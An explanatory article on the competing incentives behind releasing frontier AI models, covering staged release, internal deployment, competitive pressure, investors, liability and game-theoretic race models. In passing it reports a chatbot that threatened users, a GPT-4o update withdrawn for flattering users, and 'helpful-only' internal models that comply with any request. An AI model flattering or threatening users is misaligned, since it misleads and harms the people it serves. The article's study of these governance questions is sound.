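# Incentives and competing interests in decisions to release powerful AI models

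## What a release decision is and who has a stake in it

A release decision is the choice of when to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available, to whom, in what form and with what safeguards. It includes the choice to withdraw a model that people already use. Release decisions matter most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, because the same skill can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them and also help criminals exploit them. A small number of companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The developer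 normally decides on release, but many other parties gain or lose from the decision, and some of them can change it.

### The range of options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from a system that only its developer can use to one that anybody can download and rebuild. Public debate often treats a model as either open or closed.

The most closed option is for a company to keep the model for its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that the system is already doing useful work, but only within the organisation that made it. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. They may also let a model read private code or start training runs, which outside customers cannot do.

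The company can next give access to trusted partners, organisations that it chooses to receive the model before the public does. In 2026, Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a select group, then released Fable, a version with the same underlying capabilities and more safety filters, for general use (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Widening access in steps like this is called a staged release. In an early example from 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months. Between releases, the company and outside partners studied how people might misuse it.

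With paid access, the model stays on the company's servers. People use it through an app or send it requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The researcher Toby Shevlane called this kind of arrangement "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as controlled interfaces that let a developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access.

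A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, run and modify this open-weight model. A fully open release also includes the training data and code. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to strategic reasons for companies to give away such expensive models, alongside a belief in open science. The French developer Mistral AI, for instance, presents its open models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. Open weights also let groups with little money adapt a model to a minority language or a specialised task, and let independent researchers examine it closely.

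Solaiman separates the technical form of access from who receives it. A company can open a hosted service to everyone or restrict a download to approved applicants, and it can vary the safeguards independently of the form of access and the recipients. With Mythos and Fable, Anthropic in effect made two release decisions about the same set of capabilities.

### Which steps can be reversed

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can tighten the safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a user or shut the service down. It can do none of these things after publishing the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary of the release spectrum between these two cases. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies of a dangerous model. This deters many casual misusers, but anyone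 who has stored a copy can keep it and pass it on.

A company can cross this boundary by accident. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version first, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Theft would have much the same result, except that the thief would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

Even where withdrawal is possible, it only stops further use. Code the model has written and anything users have learned from it remain, and businesses that rely on the model must find a substitute. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). General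 access returned at the end of the month.

Internal use is easier to stop than a wider release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused its staff's access to a model trained for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The episode supports starting small, since a narrow release can produce evidence that laboratory tests do not and is still easy to reverse. But a narrow release may also miss failures that appear only among millions of users whose habits differ from those of engineers or chosen partners.

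A developer needs stronger evidence of safety before releasing a model's weights openly, because it cannot recall them if it later finds a problem. OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 on safety grounds before releasing it in August 2025. A developer that waits can still release the model later, although customers who went elsewhere in the meantime may not come back.

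### Slowing release and slowing development

A company can use a model that it has not released to the public. Companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, and one of the main uses is AI research. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public release because what a company does with its best model today shapes what it can offer next year. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company's model Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

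The effect may be large. Anthropic estimated an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff from Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as an example of what a company can disclose. Research would not necessarily go four times as fast, since experiments also need computing time and people have to judge the results. Still, a company with such a model gains something important from it before selling any access. Withholding the model could even speed up research if computing power that would have served customers goes to experiments instead, but the company would forgo revenue that would have paid for more computing power.

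Charnock and colleagues also define an internally deployed model as any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training data or running safety evaluations, whether or not the public can use it too. They reject the usual definition, which covers only models that the developer alone can use. The wider definition matters because a model keeps contributing to its successors after it goes on sale.

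OpenAI, for example, has separate safety rules for developing and releasing a model. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own precautions.

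Pacing means deliberately developing or releasing models more slowly so that safeguards can catch up, with or without a full pause. OpenAI slowed development in the summer of 2026, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Slower development usually delays release, but a company can also delay release without slowing development, so a proposal to "slow down" is hard to assess until its supporters specify whether they want slower development or only later release.

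### Who gains, who loses and who can act

The table sets out the main interests in broad terms. "Early" means sooner, or with less testing, than a more cautious developer would choose.

| Party | Gains from early release | May lose from early release | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Revenue, users, experience from real use | Reputation, lawsuits, secrecy about its methods | Makes the decision and sets the terms of access |
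| Investors | Sales growth and a higher share price | Their stake, if an accident or a government order stops sales | Funding, board votes, selling shares |
| Employees | More valuable shares, recognition for their work | Jobs and standing after a failure; a share of the responsibility | Internal objection, resignation, whistleblowing |
| Outside researchers | A model to study | Time to find faults before the public meets them | Published findings, testing agreements |
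| Users and business customers | Better tools sooner | Harm from errors; dependence on a service that may disappear | Spending, switching supplier, complaint |
| Regulators | Evidence from real use | Time to examine the model; public trust if harm follows | Disclosure rules, investigations, penalties |
| Governments | Tools for public agencies, economic growth, a lead over other states | Security, if hostile groups obtain the same tools | Contracts, export controls, legislation |

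Within a company, the people who know most about a model's risks may not have the final say. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. An employee who thinks leadership has chosen wrongly can object, leave or go to the authorities. Going to the authorities is safer in some places than in others. Kwon and Casper found that, as of January 2026, California's law on frontier AI protected certain employees who became whistleblowers, but New York's did not.

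Investors do not always benefit from a fast release, because they have reason to want a model to stay on the market as well as to reach it. Anthropic reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and then filed for an initial public offering, competing with OpenAI to list first. Bove identifies two threats to that plan, which are open hostility with the US administration and the continuing possibility that officials might switch off the company's models again.

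Outside researchers usually need the company's permission to examine a model before release. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such access lets researchers find problems while there is still time to fix them, but the company still decides whom to admit. Other researchers would gain more from open weights, which they could study without permission.

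Customers care about the form of a release as well as its date. Anthropic acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards on Fable were too broad. Other customers, such as a bank or a hospital, may value a dependable service over getting the newest model a month early.

Release helps regulators by making a model more visible. Users report faults, journalists write about them and rivals run their own tests. A model in internal use produces no such signals. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules, in force or proposed, and found gaps in how all of them handle internal use. The California and New York rules cover it explicitly but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Under the US federal bill they examined, enforcement would apply only once a company released a system externally. A regulator with such powers might see less of a powerful model if the developer kept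 it private, whether for good reasons or bad.

A government can hold several of these interests at once, and they can conflict. The US government buys AI services, regulates the companies that sell them and competes with other states for strategic advantage (the military, intelligence or economic gain it expects from better AI). The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Yet when the government began to lift its June restrictions, federal agencies were among the first to regain access to Mythos. A Commerce Department spokesman said the aim was to ensure that America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). Staying in the lead favours wide and early release, while safeguarding security may favour delay.

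### Costs that fall on others, and costs that fall on everyone

People who neither build nor use a model are not in the table. They have little say in its release but can still be harmed by it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that people use to make fake intimate images of others without their consent. The price of the product does not include the harm to the victims. A company has less financial reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to one model. Lawsuits could make companies pay for some of the harm, but it remains unclear how well existing liability law would do so.

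Outsiders can also benefit from a release. If a hospital uses a new model to find and repair a weakness in its computers, its patients are safer even though they paid the developer nothing. Delay can therefore harm outsiders too, so the existence of externalities does not by itself show whether companies release too early or too late. The argument that they release too early depends on the harms of release being larger, or harder to undo, than the benefits that delay would postpone.

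Companies also face a collective-action problem, a situation in which each party's best choice on its own leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. When spectators at a football match stand to see better, those behind them must stand too, until everyone is standing with no better view than before and anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Similarly, a company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to one that does not, but if all of them waited, none would lose its place. Competitive pressure is the part of a company's reason to release sooner, or to test less, that would disappear if its rivals waited too.

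Judging a model by its marginal risk, a common approach, can make this problem harder to notice. Some developers ask how much danger a new model adds to what existing models already pose. This is reasonable for any single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent is freely available. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large increase in total risk.

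An agreement among companies could relieve the competitive pressure but leave the externality in place, because it would give them no new reason to count the harm to outsiders. The companies might also agree on terms that benefit themselves and harm customers or smaller rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) therefore pairs collective action among developers with government measures that "shift incentives" and help with monitoring.

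## What waiting costs a company and its investors

Delaying a model's release costs a company money even when it has no rivals, because the company earns nothing from the model while still paying wages and computing bills. Competition adds to this cost. Only the added part, which would disappear if rivals waited too, is competitive pressure.

If every developer waited a month to release new models, a company whose model could find faults in a hospital's software would still have reasons to release it sooner. It would want to be useful to the hospital, which would otherwise go without such a model for that month, and it would want to start learning from real use. But it would no longer fear that the hospital would sign a contract with another developer during the wait, or that a rival's launch would make its model look out of date before anyone had tried it.

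Some reasons for hurrying are mixed. An investor may want revenue soon because the company has debts to pay, or because slower growth than a rival's would look bad. Only the second reason would disappear if rivals also waited. If the American companies hold back and the Chinese ones do not, the American companies still face some pressure. A reason that depends on rivals is not necessarily worse than one that doesn't. A manager who wants a bonus has a reason to rush a launch even if every rival waits, and competition sometimes gives people a useful product sooner and at a lower price.

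*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) makes the comparison mathematically. In its analysis, a firm without rivals keeps improving its model until another month of work would raise the model's value by a smaller percentage than the firm would lose by being paid a month later. A firm with a rival releases before that point because the first to release takes the larger share of the market. The time between the two dates is how much sooner the firm releases because of competition.

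### The few months in which a model pays for itself

In June 2026, after the US government had held up releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that even short delays are expensive (quoted in Willison, 2026). Training a frontier model costs an enormous sum, and Ball said the company recovers "a significant fraction" of it in the few months after broad release. Rivals then catch up with similar models and profit margins fall, so every week of delay shortens the profitable period.

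In Ball's account, that period ends when rivals catch up, regardless of when the company launches, so launching late shortens it. The argument depends on this, because if the period always lasted six months from launch, a company that launched a month late would earn the same money a month later.

In an invented example, a company has a model ready on 1 January and expects a rival to match it on 1 July. Until then the model will earn $100 million a month, or $600 million in all. The company is considering another month of safety testing. Money loses 1% of its value for each month it arrives late.

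| Choice | Company launches | Rival launches | Months at the frontier | Revenue, valued from 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 1 January | 1 July | 6 | $600 million |
| Only the company waits | 1 February | 1 July | 5 | about $500 million |
| Both wait | 1 February | 1 August | 6 | about $594 million |

Waiting costs the company about $100 million if it waits alone, but only about $6 million if its competitors wait too. The $6 million is the cost of being paid later, and the other $94 million or so is the cost of competitive pressure.

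The estimate depends on what customers do during the delay and, most of all, on how long the new model stays profitable. If customers would spend $40 million on the company's older model during the extra month, the loss from waiting alone falls to about $60 million. It rises if some customers leave for good. If the same $600 million came in over three months, a month's delay would cost $200 million. Faster releases shorten the profitable period, so each week of testing costs more, which gives companies a reason to speed up further.

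Ball gave no figures in the quoted passage, but Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 offer a partial check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion and links its slower growth to a period when rivals' models compared better with its own, which fits Ball's account. But revenue still rose 45% in three months, so customers did not desert the company as soon as it lost its lead. Mowshowitz also mentions other possible causes of the slowdown, including seasonal demand and customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model.

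Training costs also affect the release date less directly than Ball's wording suggests. By the time a model is ready, the company has already spent the money and cannot get it back by hurrying, so the financial reason to release sooner is the revenue still to come. Training costs matter more for the next model, because investors will fund it only if they expect to recover their money.

Ball also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers. Companies would still have this reason to release widely if all their rivals faced the same restriction.

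### Faster launches and shorter tests

Google's launch of a chatbot in 2023 is an unusually clear case of a company changing course because of a rival. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public, partly out of concern for its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine a day later.

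An advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press noticed. Ten days after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft had to limit conversations to five turns because the chatbot had threatened users and declared its love for a journalist in longer ones.

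Google already had the technology in 2021. The main change by February 2023 was that a rival had released a chatbot, so much of Google's hurry meets the test for competitive pressure. Some of it does not, because Google also learned from ChatGPT's popularity that people wanted such a product. The rewards for speed were uneven. ChatGPT, which came first, kept its lead among chatbots, but Bing's share of worldwide searches rose by less than one percentage point in the following year, according to the analytics firm StatCounter.

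Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe shorter safety tests at OpenAI. The company had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. The company said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models, compared with months in the past. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

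These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources. A shorter test can also be a better one. OpenAI said it had automated parts of the process, and a model that closely resembles its predecessor needs less new testing. But a test lasting a few days would miss a problem that takes testers two months to find. Rivals' influence is harder to establish, since companies also set launch dates for marketing reasons. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it had Google in mind.

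OpenAI had its own "code red" on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and his order delayed some products, including advertising in ChatGPT. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Qi presents the episode as the predictable result of a race. The episode is good evidence that a rival's release can change a company's plans, but it does not show that OpenAI shortened its tests.

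OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released new leading models between 12 and 24 November 2025. By June 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, describing "constant leapfrogging". Companies can release models often and still test them carefully if each model is only a small step beyond the last, but they have less time to learn how people use one model before the next arrives.

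### What AI researchers expect companies to do

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether a company would sell a model good enough to speed up AI research or keep it for itself. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations.

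Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on the company or the government. Financial pressure came up as a reason to release in ten of the 25 transcripts. A startup founder said companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue, so "holding a model back is expensive". But competition came up in twelve transcripts as a reason to keep the model internal, because selling it would also speed up rivals' research. The shortage of computing power for a company's own experiments came up in ten.

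Rivalry can delay a release as well as speed it up. A model that writes advertisements helps a competitor very little, so its developer has good reason to sell it. A model that designs better models could help a competitor much more, and its developer may earn more from using it than from selling it. If every company agreed to wait, the fear of helping rivals would be a weaker reason for secrecy, but the shortage of computing power would still be a reason.

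The researchers' method limits what the numbers can show. Field read the transcripts and devised the categories alone, and nobody repeated the work to see whether a second reader would agree. To sort participants into groups, such as those who expected internal use, the team had the AI model Claude classify each transcript separately. Ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The transcript counts also show only how many people raised a point, not how much weight they gave it.

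Field and colleagues' category of "financial pressures" includes both the need to satisfy investors and the belief that no company can hold back while others release. If rivals waited, that belief would disappear but at least part of the need to satisfy investors would remain, so the count of ten cannot be used to measure competitive pressure. Interviews record what people believe, and most of the people interviewed do not decide when a model goes on sale. Board minutes or internal emails showing how a company chose a release date would be stronger evidence.

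### Dependence on investors

The sums involved have changed how AI companies are organised. DeLong's *We Once Again Need to Raise More Capital than We Had Imagined* quotes OpenAI's explanation in December 2024 that its non-profit structure had to change so that it could raise money on "conventional terms". A $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese firm SoftBank in 2025 could then have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors were clearly using their power over the company, although they used it to change its legal form and did not ask for an earlier release.

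By February 2026, even the largest developers needed more money than private investors could easily supply, according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026). In June, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

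Anthropic's $81.3 billion will pay for about one year of computing. Much larger contracts follow, which the company cannot cancel (Cirrone and Chu, 2026, *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the total commitments at $750 billion in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) later put them at $900.9 billion, against revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. At that rate, the commitments equal about 20 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing fast.

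Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their spending quickly. Mills explains that if the company missed certain payments, it could be in default on other agreements and lose access to computers. Delaying a release reduces income but not these bills, even if every rival also waits. Companies with large fixed payments may therefore resist even a joint delay, though one appeared to cost little in the example above.

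The danger is not immediate, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz calculates from the company's filing that before the IPO it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can survive a month's delay, but a smaller developer about to run out of money may be unable to wait.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety and delay

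A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a document describing the risks to investors. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages in the risk section of the 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's.

Anthropic warned investors that both moving too fast and being cautious could hurt its business. It wrote that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, which could lead to accidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation. It also warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors' and slow its revenue growth. As an example, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen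 its defences against theft of the weights. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up time for security, even shortly before an IPO. But the delay came at the start of development, when a company may be able to make up lost time before launch.

Lawyers write these sections partly to protect a company from later claims that it hid something, so the warnings are a poor guide to how likely each danger is. Their intended readers are shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the document contains little about the risks to everyone else. Harm to other people affects the share price only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it.

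Anthropic's shareholders have less formal power than those of most companies. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake. Anthropic set up the trust because, as it explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law allows directors of public benefit corporations to weigh the public interest but does not make them answer to the public.

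Shareholders who dislike a delay cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. Selling can lower the share price, which makes new capital more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares. In June, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) raised the possibility that some investors would pay less for the stock because of the company's public purpose. Any such discount was not obvious on 19 November, when the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion.

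Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended slower development in an interview that day, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). He said AI had made it possible to drive at 200 miles an hour, but the company might choose 90 and spend the rest of its effort on safety. Investors could still buy shares after hearing this. They may have believed that caution would be profitable, or doubted that Anthropic would slow down much. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the company will not adopt most of its pacing proposals unless the rest of the industry does too.

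### How investors reacted to the delays of June 2026

In June 2026, soon after Anthropic had to suspend Mythos and Fable, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that such intervention was "hugely bearish", meaning it should push prices down, and spoke of "re-rating pressure". Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it, so they may pay less for the same current sales if officials can hold up its best products.

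Others minded the unpredictability more than the delay itself. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said that it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Investors can plan for a rule that adds four weeks to every release more easily than for an order that may come at any time and last for an unknown period. Such an order may also hold up one company while a rival continues to sell. In the earlier example, a fixed testing period for everyone resembles the case where both companies wait, and a sudden order to one company resembles the case where it waits alone.

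Later prices give some indication of how investors as a whole responded, which a few quotations cannot show. The November offering valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, so any re-rating was either short-lived or smaller than the effect of the company's growth.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, in the strongest test so far of who controls an AI company. The board belonged to a non-profit whose legal duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and the board told it of the decision only minutes before the public announcement.

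Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who wished to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Their reasons included loyalty to Altman and anger at how little the board had explained. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal had put in doubt an upcoming sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

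The directors had the legal power to act but could not run a company without its staff. Microsoft's influence came largely from the jobs it could offer them, so investors or employees alone would probably have struggled to reverse the decision.

The crisis is weaker evidence about release decisions than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director, had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude, and Altman had objected to the paper. But no particular model was waiting for the board's approval, and employees who will fight to keep their chief executive might still accept a two-month delay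 to a product.

Any arrangement that relies on independent directors may have a weakness. At Anthropic, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust would need their support to block a release. Employees can also press for caution, though one person has less effect than 700. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huamani credits the message with starting a discussion across the industry.

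### Haste has costs too

A company that releases too soon may have to withdraw the product, pay damages or win back its customers. Suppose the model in the earlier example may have a hidden fault, which another month of testing would certainly find. If the fault were discovered after launch, the company would have to withdraw the model for two months and would lose $200 million. Waiting costs the company $100 million if its rival does not wait, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above 50%. If the rival waits too, the cost is $6 million and the threshold falls to 3%.

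If the company would also have to pay $800 million in compensation to people harmed by the fault, waiting makes financial sense whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%, even if rivals don't wait. Liability can therefore make a company more careful without any agreement among rivals, as long as the company expects to have to pay.

OpenAI has already faced some of these consequences. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had launched the update anyway because other results looked good. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and cut its safety testing to a week. OpenAI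 denies responsibility for the death. If courts accept arguments of this kind, plaintiffs will be able to use shortened safety testing as evidence against a company.

Liability is a weaker deterrent for the largest harms. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning to investors that a catastrophic incident would be too large for any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover. A company cannot pay out more than it owns. Once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no further reason to prevent it.

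Large customers can punish a company for a hasty release sooner than a court can. Anthropic depends on a few of them for much of its revenue and has warned that losing even one could hurt its finances. It also uses its reputation for safety to attract businesses. But Axios reported in February 2026 that Anthropic faced growing pressure from customers who wanted fewer limits on its models.

A good reputation also protects a company only partly, because the public may not distinguish between developers after a serious accident. Anthropic told investors that an incident involving any frontier AI could bring a backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", even if its own models had done no harm. Each developer therefore has a financial interest in its rivals being careful. But a company that delays a model to prevent such an accident bears the whole cost of the delay, while its competitors share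 the benefit.

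## How a race between companies is modelled

A company loses much less by waiting to release a model if its rival waits too, but it usually has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. Economists study such choices with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They write down what each company would get from every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no company could do better by changing only its own choice.

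If companies cared only about revenue, they would not want to wait even together, because a joint delay would still lose each of them a little revenue. Formal models of AI races therefore add a danger that grows as companies hurry and would hurt both of them. Most of these models describe how fast companies develop AI and include little about when they release it, but the same reasoning applies to release whenever a company could use the extra time to make its AI safer.

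### Two games with different remedies

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each either pace or race. The first number in each cell of the table is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A gets more by racing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation first tried out on colleagues in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of the payoffs, so any numbers in the same order would give the same result.

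Now suppose that racing alone could cause a disaster that would hit the racer too, which lowers its value from 4 to 2.5.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pace, A now does best by pacing. If A expects B to race, A still does best by racing, which gives it 2 rather than 1. The game has two equilibria, and both companies prefer the one in which they pace. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

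In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pace achieves nothing by itself, because each company would gain by breaking it even if it fully trusted the other. The companies need enforcement that changes the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would cut the payoff for racing from 4 to 2.5 if the rival paced, and from 2 to 0.5 if the rival also raced. Pacing would then be the better choice in both cases.

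In the assurance game, the companies will pace without a penalty if each has good reason to believe that the other will too. With these numbers, A should pace if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pace. If A has no idea what B will do and treats both choices as equally likely, it will race, because racing is worth 2.25 on average and pacing only 2. Inspections or shared test results could make A more confident that B will pace. A promise alone might not, because even if B planned to race, it would want A to pace (B would get 2.5 instead of 2) and so would have a reason to promise falsely.

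Repeating the prisoner's dilemma with each new generation of AI can help companies cooperate. They can agree to pace until one of them races, and to race in every round after that. A company that breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, compared with keeping it. The threat of permanent racing is enough to deter this if a company values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. The threat fails if a company expects the present round to settle the race.

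*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs above: large gains from pacing together, small gains from racing alone, large losses from racing together, and small losses for a company that paces alone. The fifth is trust, which affects what each company expects the other to do.

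Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, because companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and often do better. They also note that a price war is a collective-action problem for companies but good for their customers. The tables include only the companies' own payoffs, so readers can't tell from them whether the public would benefit from a joint slowdown.

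### Choosing how much safety to give up

A choice between pacing and racing leaves out the intermediate amounts of testing that real companies can do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

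The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets a payoff of 1; otherwise, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. The losers' payoff after a success depends on "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. At enmity 0 they do not care who wins, and at enmity 1 they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

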